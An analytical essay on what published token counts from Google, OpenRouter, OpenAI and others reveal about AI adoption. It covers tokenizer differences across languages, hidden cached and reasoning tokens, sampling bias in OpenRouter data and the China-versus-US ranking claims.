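# What token usage statistics can and cannot tell us about AI diffusion

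## What a token is, and what it means for a technology to spread

Token usage statistics are counts of the tokens that language models process. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text and other data, often a word or part of one. Google and other AI companies publish such counts, as do the Chinese government and OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers access hundreds of models. The totals run into the trillions and have grown very fast, and people often use them to measure how far AI has spread. Whether they are a good measure depends on what the counts include and what "spread" means.

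### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model works on these numbers and produces its reply as numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Common English words are usually one token each, and rare ones are several. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The same word can become a different token if it is capitalized or has a space in front of it, as with "red", "Red" and " red".

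Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a very common method, a program starts with single bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often in the sample into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent sequences become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. Because English dominates most samples, text in other languages usually takes more tokens for the same content. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained tokenizers on equal amounts of European Parliament text, varying only the share of French. A French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English version when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of the sample was French.

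Serval also ran one set of news articles, in English and in professional translations, through the tokenizers of widely used current models. Most tokenizers split the English text into 52,000 to 54,000 tokens, but the tokenizer in Anthropic's recent Claude models split it into 84,000. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokenizer. Hindi needed 1.3 to 4.6 times as many, and Khmer 2.4 to 14 times. Simplified Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. The differences between languages and between tokenizers compound, so the French articles come to 122,000 tokens on Claude's tokenizer, more than twice the count for the English versions on OpenAI's.

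The gaps also change over time. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The Bengali version took about 6.1 times as many tokens as the English on OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer, and about 1.7 times as many on its 2024 tokenizer. If the English count stayed about the same, someone who kept writing to a model in Bengali as before would have used just over a quarter as many tokens after the switch. Amharic improved much less and still takes 6.8 times as many tokens as English.

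Dividing tokens by the length of the text does not correct for all this, because length has the same problem. Which language appears to use more tokens depends on whether length is measured in bytes or characters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) compares Bengali with English both ways. Bengali takes fewer tokens than English per byte of stored text (1.1 against 1.45), but twice as many per character, because computers store a Bengali character in more bytes.

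Pictures, sound and video also become tokens, at rates the developer sets. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists a small image as 258 tokens, a second of audio as 32, and a second of video as roughly 100 or 300, depending on the resolution. An hour's lecture of 9,000 words is about 12,000 tokens as a written transcript and about 115,000 as a sound recording. As video at the higher rate, it is about 1.08 million tokens, 90 times as many as the transcript, even though the user may be asking the same question about it. In a newer mode, the model loads only the parts of the video it needs to answer the question, which perhaps reduces the count to 108,000.

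### What a total adds together

A model processes input tokens and generates output tokens. Each category includes a type of token that users rarely notice.

Part of the input is often cached. When a request begins with the same material as an earlier one, such as a long set of instructions or the conversation so far, the provider can reuse stored calculations and skip most of the work. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on most of its recent models and a twentieth on some, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the output is reasoning, which is text the model generates before its answer and the user does not see. OpenAI bills reasoning at the output price and says it can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. Developers can raise or lower the amount with an "effort" setting.

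A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, contains an example bill. The request has 500 tokens of new input and 2,000 of cached input, and the model produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. The total is about 5,800 tokens, of which the user typed or read at most 800. The answer, about 225 English words, is about 5% of the total. The 2,000 cached tokens count in full toward the total, but they cost the same as 200 new input tokens because cached input is a tenth of the price.

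Anyone who publishes a total has to decide which of these to include. In the usage figures that OpenAI gives its business customers, the input count includes cached tokens as well as new ones, and combines text, audio and images. Other publishers may count differently. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) tried to estimate how many tokens the world consumes, which was difficult because some figures cover only output and others cover everything a model processes. For the request above, counting only output gives 3,300 tokens, and counting everything gives 5,800.

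### The comparison with the kilowatt-hour

Tokens are an uneven unit, but AI companies count them mainly for billing. They sell access to their models through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests, and they charge by the token, so they need an exact count. The count also roughly reflects the load on their machines.

At an infrastructure summit in Washington in March 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* applies the idea to economic measurement. Because billing leaves a record of every request, economists can track AI use almost as it happens, whereas a survey takes months and relies on people's memories. Few earlier technologies produced such detailed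 usage records so early. *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, uses OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and users to build an index of AI consumption.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the token to the kilowatt-hour of the industrial age and the bandwidth of the information age, and claims that token spending objectively quantifies both the complexity of a task and the productivity of AI. This is a much stronger claim than that tokens are a convenient billing unit, and the paper weakens it in a footnote, which concedes that tokens, unlike units of money, differ a good deal in usefulness and in how much information they carry. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) likewise observes that a short instruction can shape a model's whole response, while a redundant passage of background takes up memory and adds little.

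The comparison also fails on physical grounds. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules in every country and every year. A token has no such fixed size, as the differences between tokenizers show, and no fixed cost either. Litowitz and colleagues, who use the token much as energy analysts use the kilowatt-hour, put the electricity needed for one output token at between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours depending on the size of the model, a twentyfold range. Their estimate for the middle of 2024, about a trillion tokens a day worldwide, works out at 125 tokens per person, or roughly a paragraph. As a guide to the scale of the industry that is useful. But it is an average over everyone alive, and it would be the same if a few million people accounted for all of it. (Kilowatt-hours have a similar weakness as a record of how electricity spread.)

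### Breadth, intensity and value

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries over time. Any claim about diffusion has to name the population, because AI may have reached most of a country's large companies but few of its small ones. Three quantities that can be called diffusion are easy to confuse.

Breadth is the share of the population that uses the technology, which economists call the extensive margin. Intensity, or the intensive margin, is how much each user uses it. Suppose that 80% of firms in one country ask a model a few questions a week, while 5% of firms in another country run models around the clock. The second country could easily have the higher token count, even though AI has spread further in the first by any ordinary meaning of the word.

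Value is the benefit that use produces, such as time saved, better work or more output. It does not necessarily rise with intensity. Semafor reported in April 2026 that Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, whose employees kept asking for more tokens, wanted to know whether they were "doing something productive" with them or planning holidays and checking the weather in Tokyo. A token count cannot show which. National accounts have a similar problem. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much AI the United States produces by adjusting spending for improvements in quality, which they measure by scores on standard tests. They acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is still uncertain.

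### Four terms in every total

Any total of tokens is the product of four quantities:

total tokens = users × tasks per user × model calls per task × tokens per call

A model call is one request to a model and the reply it returns. The equation is true by definition, however people behave, as long as each term after the first is an average over the same users and the same period. Tasks per user is all tasks divided by all users, calls per task is all calls divided by all tasks, and so on, so when the terms are multiplied, everything cancels except the total.

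Suppose that 100 people each do 10 tasks with a model, and each task takes one call of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1 million tokens. Now suppose they do the same tasks with an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Each task takes 30 calls, and each call averages 20,000 tokens because the agent rereads its earlier work at every step. The total is now 600 million tokens, 600 times as many, although the number of users and tasks is the same.

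Other changes would have produced the same figure:

| | Users | Tasks per user | Calls per task | Tokens per call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Same people, now with agents | 100 | 10 | 30 | 20,000 | 600 million |
| More people, same habits | 60,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 600 million |
| One heavy user with agents | 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 20,000 | 600 million |

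Breadth is unchanged from the starting point in the second row, 600 times greater in the third, and 99% lower in the fourth. Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart.

Value appears nowhere in the equation. One could write a second one for it:

total value = users × tasks per user × value per task

Total tokens and total value both depend on how many people use AI and how many tasks they use it for. If the token total rises because either of these grows, value probably rises too, though not necessarily in proportion. If it rises because each task takes more calls or longer ones, the effect on value depends on whether the extra computation improves the result. An agent can finish work that a single reply could not, which raises the value of each task along with the tokens. But an agent can also use the extra tokens to repeat earlier work, and the token total would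 be the same.

The last term is the one that can most easily change without any change in what people do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price per token the same but changed the tokenizer, so that the same input produced 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as on the previous version. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that costs rose by 12% to 27% for OpenRouter traffic that had moved from the old version to the new, except on short prompts. Longer replies also raise the token count. Korinek and McKelvey cite a trend of models' responses to benchmark questions growing about 2.2 times longer each year, and they correct for it when they estimate how fast the price of AI is falling. A change in the mix of languages, a shift from text to video or a higher effort setting would also change the total, even if the number of users stayed the same.

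To interpret a rise in a published total, a reader needs to know which term changed. The company that runs the model can work out part of this from its own records. OpenAI's usage data, for example, list both requests and tokens, and dividing tokens by requests gives tokens per call. The remaining terms are harder to recover, because one account may belong to a single programmer or to a firm with thousands of staff, and a stream of requests does not usually show where one task ends and the next begins.

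## OpenRouter's usage data: who is in the sample

Much of the published research on token use relies on OpenRouter's records. A software developer sends a request to OpenRouter, naming the model to use. OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs the model and charges the developer the model's listed price per token plus a small fee. The developer can switch to another model by changing one name in the code.

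According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the platform processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 through November 2026, 25 times as many as in the previous twelve months. It handled 209 billion requests, averaging about 15,000 tokens each.

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of input and output tokens, the speed of the reply and whether the model called a tool. It also knows which account sent the request and that account's billing country. Outside researchers work with these logs but do not see the text of the requests.

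Any AI company's billing records show actual use, but OpenRouter's also cover models from competing companies. A programmer who switches from Claude to Gemini disappears from Anthropic's records and appears in Google's as a new customer, but OpenRouter records the switch under one account. Economists have used the data to study how buyers choose between models, how they respond to prices, and how AI use relates to the stock market.

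### The 100-trillion-token study

The best-known description of the data is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google program that assigns a topic based on up to the first 1,000 characters. These were chosen at random, but only from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The topic figures therefore exclude customers who refused, perhaps because their work is confidential.

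In the study, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, although the consistent topic data begin in May. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Open-weight models from Chinese developers averaged 13% of tokens over the year, with a weekly share as low as 1.2% at the start.

The OpenRouter study reports surprisingly heavy use of the models for roleplay, which includes interactive fiction, games and conversations with invented characters. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, compared with 15% to 20% for programming. One likely reason is that open-weight models often have weaker content filters than commercial ones. Across all models, roleplay used nearly as many tokens as programming.

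Aubakirova and colleagues use billing addresses to attribute 47% of tokens to the United States, 9% to Singapore, 7.5% to Germany, 6% to China and 1.6% to India. Africa accounts for less than half a percent. Singapore has about six million people but more than five times India's share, which probably reflects where companies register and pay more than where people use the models. Aubakirova and colleagues caution that one billing address can cover staff in several regions. Their tables are also slightly inconsistent, since the United States and Canada add up to 49% but the whole of North America is listed at 47%.

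Some of the results are clues to who the customers are. About 83% of tokens are in English. Within the "science" category, 80% of tokens concern machine learning and AI, so the scientists on OpenRouter appear to be mainly people who build AI systems rather than biologists or physicists.

In their list of limitations, Aubakirova and colleagues say that the data come from one platform and leave out use by large enterprises, models that people run on their own machines, and companies' internal systems. They give the example of small models, which lost share on OpenRouter but may well have grown in total use, because they are the models people most often run themselves. Yet they also call the platform "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics", citing its size and diversity.

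A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Random error is negligible with billions of requests, but adding more tokens from the same kind of customer does not reduce selection bias, which arises when the observed users differ from the population of interest. Diversity helps if the mix of customers resembles that of the wider market, but the study does not compare the two.

The mix of models used on the platform is also unstable. The study described the open-weight share as having settled at roughly 30%, but OpenRouter put it at 78% by the week of November 23, 2026. The platform's data alone can't show whether the whole market shifted toward open-weight models or only OpenRouter's customers did.

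### Tokens, dollars and users in one index

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), first circulated as *AI Premium*, uses a longer and more detailed extract. It covers 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, with a separate entry for each account, model and day. The average account uses more than five models, and seven in ten accounts use models from at least two providers.

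The paper combines the weekly growth of tokens, dollars spent and active users into one index by taking the first principal component, the weighted sum that accounts for as much of their joint variation as possible. This component accounts for 56.5% of the variation, compared with 100% if the three series always moved together and about 33% if they were unrelated. So even on a single platform, weekly growth in tokens is only weakly correlated with growth in the number of users.

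They then estimate how closely each American company's share price follows the index, after allowing for overall market movements, and sort the companies into five groups every week. Over 108 weeks, the group that followed the index most closely earned 0.60 percentage points a week more than the group that followed it least. The gap fell to 0.34 points when they excluded weeks in which leading developers released new models. It was 0.52 points with an index built from closed models and 0.23 points with one built from open-weight models.

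This suggests that changes in OpenRouter usage contain information that matters to investors. It doesn't show that the platform's customers resemble AI users in general, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The paper says that the data "likely overrepresents sophisticated and developer users" and that the period was an early and fast-moving one. The index includes a count of users, which the paper calls the extensive margin of adoption, but the count covers only one platform. If a company builds an app on OpenRouter and 100,000 people use it, the app's traffic can all come from one account.

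### Is OpenRouter 2% of the world?

Borri and colleagues say that their data cover about 2% of the world's token consumption. They explain in a footnote that OpenRouter was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026. Google had just announced 3.2 quadrillion a month, and they estimate that the other major providers bring the world total to between 5 and 7 quadrillion. These figures put OpenRouter's share between 1.4% and 2.0%.

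The denominator is an estimate except for Google's figure, and Google may not count the same things as OpenRouter. The numerator is uncertain too. The paper's own series ends in April at 15.6 trillion tokens a week, or about 68 trillion a month, which is lower than the numerator, perhaps because the series includes only paid requests. The calculation also covers a single month, whereas the data go back to January 2024.

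It is also out of date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly totals from 437 Internet Archive copies of its web pages, and takes the latest weeks from OpenRouter's data service. The totals rise from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, a 14,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every ten weeks. The paper also compares its figures for 430 models with separate figures from OpenRouter. The levels agree well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but week-to-week changes agree less well (0.73 for the ten largest models, 0.59 for the fifty largest), so the long trend is more reliable than any one week's change.

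In the last full week of November 2026, OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens. That is a rate of about 1.08 quadrillion a month, nearly eleven times the rate behind the 2% estimate. What share of the world this represents depends on how much the world total has grown since May:

| Growth of the world total since May 2026 | World total per month | OpenRouter's share in late November |
|---|---|---|
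| None | 5–7 quadrillion | 15–22% |
| Twofold | 10–14 quadrillion | 8–11% |
| Fivefold | 25–35 quadrillion | 3–4% |
| Tenfold | 50–70 quadrillion | 1.5–2.2% |

The share is still 2% only if the rest of the world also grew about tenfold in half a year. The evidence on this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than the total Google reports for all its products, which would fit a steady share. But they also find that revenue on the platform grew roughly 10- to 30-fold a year, much faster than total revenue at OpenAI (about threefold) or Anthropic (about four and a half times). The 2% figure is a reasonable rough guide to the spring of 2026, but I would not expect it to hold for any other date.

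### Platform growth and market growth

A changing share makes OpenRouter's growth hard to interpret, because

growth of platform tokens = growth of market tokens × growth of the platform's share

where each growth figure is a multiple, such as 3 for a tripling.

Suppose the world's consumption rises from 1,000 to 3,000 trillion tokens a month while the platform's share rises from 1% to 4%. The platform's volume grows twelvefold, from 10 trillion to 120 trillion tokens a month, but the market only triples. Anyone who reads the platform's growth as the growth of AI use overstates it by a factor of four. The platform's volume would have grown just as much if the market had grown twelvefold and the share had stayed at 1%, or if the market had not grown and the share had risen to 12%.

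The share can change for reasons that have little to do with how much people use AI. If the maker of a popular coding tool switches from buying directly from Anthropic to buying through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's token count grows, although the tool's customers use it just as before. Free offers can have a similar effect. In late November 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues saw the use of xAI's models suddenly spread from programming into roleplay and other topics, at about the time some consumer apps began offering free access.

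### When reweighting can correct the bias

If a survey reaches too many young people, statisticians give each young respondent less weight and each older one more, until the age groups match the census. The same method works on OpenRouter's data for some questions.

Zhang and colleagues measure how quickly a leading model loses token share after its launch in each of twelve uses. Its share halves in about nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in roleplay, while translation shows no measurable decline. Programming makes up half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter and roleplay about a tenth. Averaging the twelve rates with these weights gives a halving time of about 11 weeks. If the weights of programming and roleplay were swapped, the same rates would give about 18 weeks. Repeating this calculation for another market requires only that market's mix of uses.

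It rests on the assumption that people who use a model for roleplay on OpenRouter behave like people who do so elsewhere. That could easily be false, since customers come to OpenRouter partly because it makes switching between models easy.

A bigger obstacle is that reweighting can only adjust groups that appear in the sample. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's buyers are application developers who want to be able to switch, and coding and general-purpose agents dominate its largest applications. Agents sent 79% of all tokens in November 2026, by OpenRouter's classification. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent, as are the model developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so reweighting cannot make the sample represent them.

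The problem is worse for breadth because a usage log contains no non-users. Estimating breadth would require the number of people or firms in each group of the population, which a census or business register can supply, and a way to assign accounts to those groups. The billing country is not enough for this. Researchers would also want to know the firm's size and industry, and how many people share the account.

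A general survey could link OpenRouter's logs to the wider population if it asked people and firms whether they reach AI models through OpenRouter, directly from a developer, through an app, on their own machines or not at all. Researchers could use the answers to estimate how likely each type of user is to appear in the logs, then weight each account by the inverse of that probability. If one in fifty small software firms that use AI appears on the platform, each such firm in the logs stands for fifty. A type of user that never appears has a probability of zero, so its weight is undefined. The survey would by itself show how widely AI is used, so the logs would be more useful for adding detail on what users do.

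### Did China overtake the United States?

The most widely repeated claim from OpenRouter's data compares China and the United States. In February 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in "global token usage" for the first time. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) restated this as a claim about the countries themselves. By October, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), was describing OpenRouter's weekly total of 172 trillion tokens as the total for "AI models worldwide".

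The figures come from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, a public list of models and the companies that developed them. Journalists add up the tokens by the developer's country, regardless of where the user is. If a company in Texas runs its software on a DeepSeek model, the tokens count toward China's total.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be:

| Tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models | Total by user's country |
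|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the United States | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Users in China | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total by developer's country | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Sorted by developer, China leads by two to one. Sorted by user, the United States leads by nine to one.

The real figures by user are less extreme but lean in the same direction. In the billing data of Aubakirova and colleagues, American accounts used almost eight times as many tokens as Chinese ones. Those data end in November 2025, before Chinese models took the lead, so the split may have changed since. But Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". People in China mostly use AI through other channels. Chinese models processed 13 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of April, or less than 2 trillion a day,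 when the Chinese government's count for the whole country was 140 trillion a day.

The claim holds for models on OpenRouter, at least in recent months. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week ending November 22, the thirtieth week in a row that Chinese models led. These sums cover only the nine most used models. The platform's total that week was 210 trillion, so the comparison leaves out 80 trillion. Even if American models had processed all of those tokens, Chinese models would still have led by 111 trillion to 99 trillion. The lead in April is less certain. Yang gives 13 trillion for Chinese models and 3 trillion for American ones out of 27 trillion, and if American models had processed the remaining 11 trillion, they would have been slightly ahead.

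Yicai Global cautions that the ranking does not measure global market share, since it leaves out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves.

A ranking by spending would also look different. Closed models, the best known of which are American, processed only 22% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November but accounted for nearly three quarters of customer spending. Their tokens were therefore roughly ten times as expensive, on average, as those from open-weight models. Money spent on a Chinese open-weight model also doesn't necessarily go to China. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the platform's revenue from open-weight models goes to third-party hosting companies.

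The ranking does show that, among developers who can switch easily and watch their costs, Chinese models went from a small share of tokens to the largest share in less than two years.

### Switching and timing

OpenRouter's data are most useful for studying change among the same buyers. If we compare an application's usage in March and April, it matters less that the application is unlike the average AI user.

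In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform. Anthropic released its successor in late February, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of that share, although its price had not changed. This was unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues find that the typical leading model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks, counting from the end of the first month. In their main estimate, newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the share that a leading model loses in its first year.

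A fall like this could come from a change in who uses the platform. If applications built on an old model shrink while others grow, the old model loses share even though nobody has switched. However, archived pages for 277 applications, which list the ten models each application used most, show that older models lost share within individual applications. Applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest.

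The weekly data also capture changes in model use, most of which a survey run every few months would miss. A new leading model typically enters an application's top ten one week after it appears on the platform, and its share there peaks after about four weeks. Overall, buyers make half of their adjustment to a change in the available models within about five and a half weeks.

These speeds apply to buyers who can easily switch models. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly, because they have to test a new model in their own systems first. Consumer apps probably switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the developer usually changes the default model for everyone on the day of a release.

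## Google's monthly token total: what the company counts

Google's monthly token total includes use by large companies with their own contracts and by people using consumer products, both missing from OpenRouter's data. It is by far the largest figure that any American company publishes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), cites the total in *I/O 2026* as evidence of adoption, calling tokens "another great proxy" for its scale, with many "representing a problem being solved". Customers' direct use of Google's models accounts for only about a quarter of the total, although Fortune (2026), in its report on the speech, described the tokens as "being gobbled up by customers".

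### The published figures

Google (2025) said at its developer conference in May 2025 that it was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month "across our products and APIs", up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The total reached 980 trillion in June and over 1.3 quadrillion by October. Google (2025) described the October total as more than 20 times the level a year earlier, so the figure for October 2024 must have been below 65 trillion. In May 2026, Pichai put the total at over 3.2 quadrillion "across our surfaces", Google's word for the places where people encounter its products, which is about 330 times the May 2024 figure.

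Google also publishes the number of tokens its API processes per minute. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, defines this as the tokens Google's own models process "via direct API use by our customers". Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, collected the rates from successive quarterly results. The table converts them to tokens per 30-day month.

| Date | Google's monthly total (trillions) | API rate per minute (billions) | API tokens per month (trillions) | API share of total |
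|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | | | |
| May 2025 | 480 | | | |
| June 2025 | 980 | | | |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 | 300 | 23% |
| Early 2026 | | 10 | 430 | |
| April 2026 | | 16 | 690 | |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 | 820 | 26% |
| July 2026 | | 22 | 950 | |
| October 2026 | | 32 | 1,380 | |

Google does not appear to have updated the monthly total since May. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave a new API rate but no new total, and Rijo's list of AI usage figures from the October results doesn't include a total either. In the latest disclosure, from early December, Pichai said that a model launched on November 18 had processed more than 100 trillion API tokens in roughly two weeks, according to Faisal (2026) in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*. At October's rate, that would be about an eighth to a sixth of all API traffic over the period.

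By October 2026, Google's API alone was processing more tokens than the whole company had a year earlier. If the API still accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, as it did in May, the monthly total would have been around 5.4 quadrillion, but that share may have changed.

### The other three quarters

Subtracting the API's 820 trillion from the total for May 2026 leaves about 2.4 quadrillion tokens. This assumes that Google counts tokens the same way in both figures, which it has not confirmed. In its announcements, Google also doesn't say whether the total includes cached input or reasoning tokens, or break the total down by product or type of data.

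Creative Strategies' *Google I/O 2025* (2025) lists Search, the Gemini app and the cloud APIs as sources of the 480 trillion tokens. That list is an analyst's reading, though it fits Google's phrase "products and APIs". Google defines its API rate as direct use by customers, which rules out the claim in O'Shei's *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (2026) that a significant part of that rate comes from Google's own Search and Workspace (its office software). O'Shei's argument applies much better to the monthly total.

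Search probably accounts for a large part of the remainder. Google places AI Overviews, which are summaries, above ordinary search results without being asked, and each one adds to the token total even if the user scrolls past it. In May 2026, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, had passed 1 billion. By July, Google had combined the two into one product, and *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes ordinary Search as merging with them.

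Google doesn't publish the number of tokens per summary, but a rough calculation shows how much that number affects the total. Suppose that each of the 2.5 billion users gets one AI Overview a day, and that the model processes 5,000 tokens for each, mostly by reading web pages. That comes to 375 trillion tokens a month, or 12% of the total. If Google's engineers had the model read four times as much material, the figure would be 1.5 quadrillion, nearly half the total, even though users typed the same searches.

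Other products have similar features. Gemini is built into Workspace, Maps lets people ask questions in ordinary language, and more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube on video pages in June 2026. If each of them had asked one question about a ten-minute video, the model would have processed about 0.3 trillion tokens using transcripts, or 25 trillion using the videos themselves at the higher resolution, based on the rates in Google's documentation. Google hasn't said which it uses.

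Image generation is probably a small part of the total. People had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. If each image took 1,000 tokens, all of them would come to 50 trillion tokens, less than 2% of a single month's total.

Google's total may also include usage by its own staff, but the company doesn't specify. Its internal AI developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May, which is over 90 trillion a month. If the total includes these tokens, they make up about 3% of it, and Google's employees added most of them in about two months.

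### Seven times the tokens, twice the users

Google's monthly token total rose about sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. Over the same period, monthly users of the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, rose about 2.25-fold, from 400 million to more than 900 million. The comparison is loose because the token total covers the whole company and the user count covers one product, but it shows that tokens can grow much faster than the number of people using Google's best-known AI product.

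For the app, Google has published enough to explain part of the gap. Daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so requests per monthly user roughly tripled. In the equation for total tokens, this means more tasks per user, more calls per task, or both. Daily users tripled in the year to July while monthly users a little more than doubled, so part of the rise comes from people using the app on more days.

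Nobody outside Google knows how many of its tokens come from the app, so similar growth in app requests and total tokens doesn't show that tokens per request stayed the same. There is good reason to think requests became longer in at least some products. The company's total doubled between May and June 2025, far too fast for growth in users to be the main cause. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* attributes much of the jump to reasoning models, citing tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the version before it. This explanation is an inference from timing and one set of tests, but it is plausible.

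The jump also affects the year's growth figure. The total grew by a factor of 6.7 from May 2025 to May 2026, but by only 3.3 from June 2025 to May 2026. Attributing the whole 6.7-fold increase to wider adoption would include the doubling between May and June 2025.

Longer questions probably explain very little. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. If a traditional search is four words, an AI Mode query is about twelve words, or roughly 16 tokens. The web pages that the model reads to answer it could easily contain thousands of tokens.

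The API figures show an even larger gap between breadth and intensity. Google reported more than 7 million developers building with its models in May 2025 and more than 8.5 million a year later, an increase of about a fifth. The later figure counts developers active in a given month, and the earlier one may not. API tokens grew 2.7-fold in the last seven months of that year, so most of the growth must have come from more tokens per developer. Some of that increase may reflect wider use, if developers' apps gained users.

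Google also counts its largest cloud customers. In the twelve months to April 2026, 330 of them each processed more than a trillion tokens, and 35 reached 10 trillion. By July, nearly 500 were above a trillion. This counts organizations, so it comes closer than the token total to measuring how widely AI is used. But a company can cross the threshold by running its existing software more often, and the count leaves out the small firms that would matter most in judging how far AI has spread.

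### Serving load and product integration

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage or practical value. This is largely right, but computing effort is useful to know because Google needs data center capacity for every token it processes, whether or not anyone reads the result. It planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $31 billion in 2022. In July, Pichai said the company still could not meet all the demand for its models.

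The total is approximate even as a measure of load, partly because the cost of processing a token falls over time. Pichai reported in April that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3. Google has also estimated that a typical text request in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, but The Decoder points out that this leaves out heavier work such as document analysis, video and agents. The estimate therefore can't be used to work out how much electricity 3.2 quadrillion tokens require.

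The total is also evidence of how thoroughly Google has built AI into its products. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain a 330-fold rise in two years, because even if the average request took 17 times as many tokens in 2026 as in 2024, the number of requests would still have grown about 19-fold. Some of those requests come from people who chose to use AI, and others from products that run a model automatically. Google could distinguish the two by publishing separate token counts for features that users deliberately open and features that run by default. It evidently tracks something similar for its business customers, since Pichai referred in July to growth in "paid token usage", but he gave no figure.

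### Figures from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's published API rate is the closest match to Google's. In October 2025, OpenAI's rate was 6 billion tokens a minute and Google's was 7 billion. OpenAI's had passed 15 billion by March 31, 2026, according to The Stack, and Google reported 16 billion a month later. If the two companies count cached and reasoning tokens the same way, they were processing similar volumes for developers.

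Comparisons often mix these rates with Google's total. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* compares OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute with Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month. OpenAI's rate comes to about 260 trillion a month, a fifth of Google's total. But neither figure measures consumer use. OpenAI's is for its API platform and so presumably leaves out ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Google's includes its consumer products, but not only those.

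Microsoft's count is also narrow. In an early 2025 statement quoted by Tunguz (2025), the company reported over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter and 50 trillion in the latest month. These totals cover only the APIs of Foundry, its service for developers. Its Copilot assistants are a separate business. Foundry also sells access to OpenAI's models, and it is unclear from the published figures whether those tokens are in Microsoft's count, OpenAI's or both, so adding the companies' totals could count some tokens twice.

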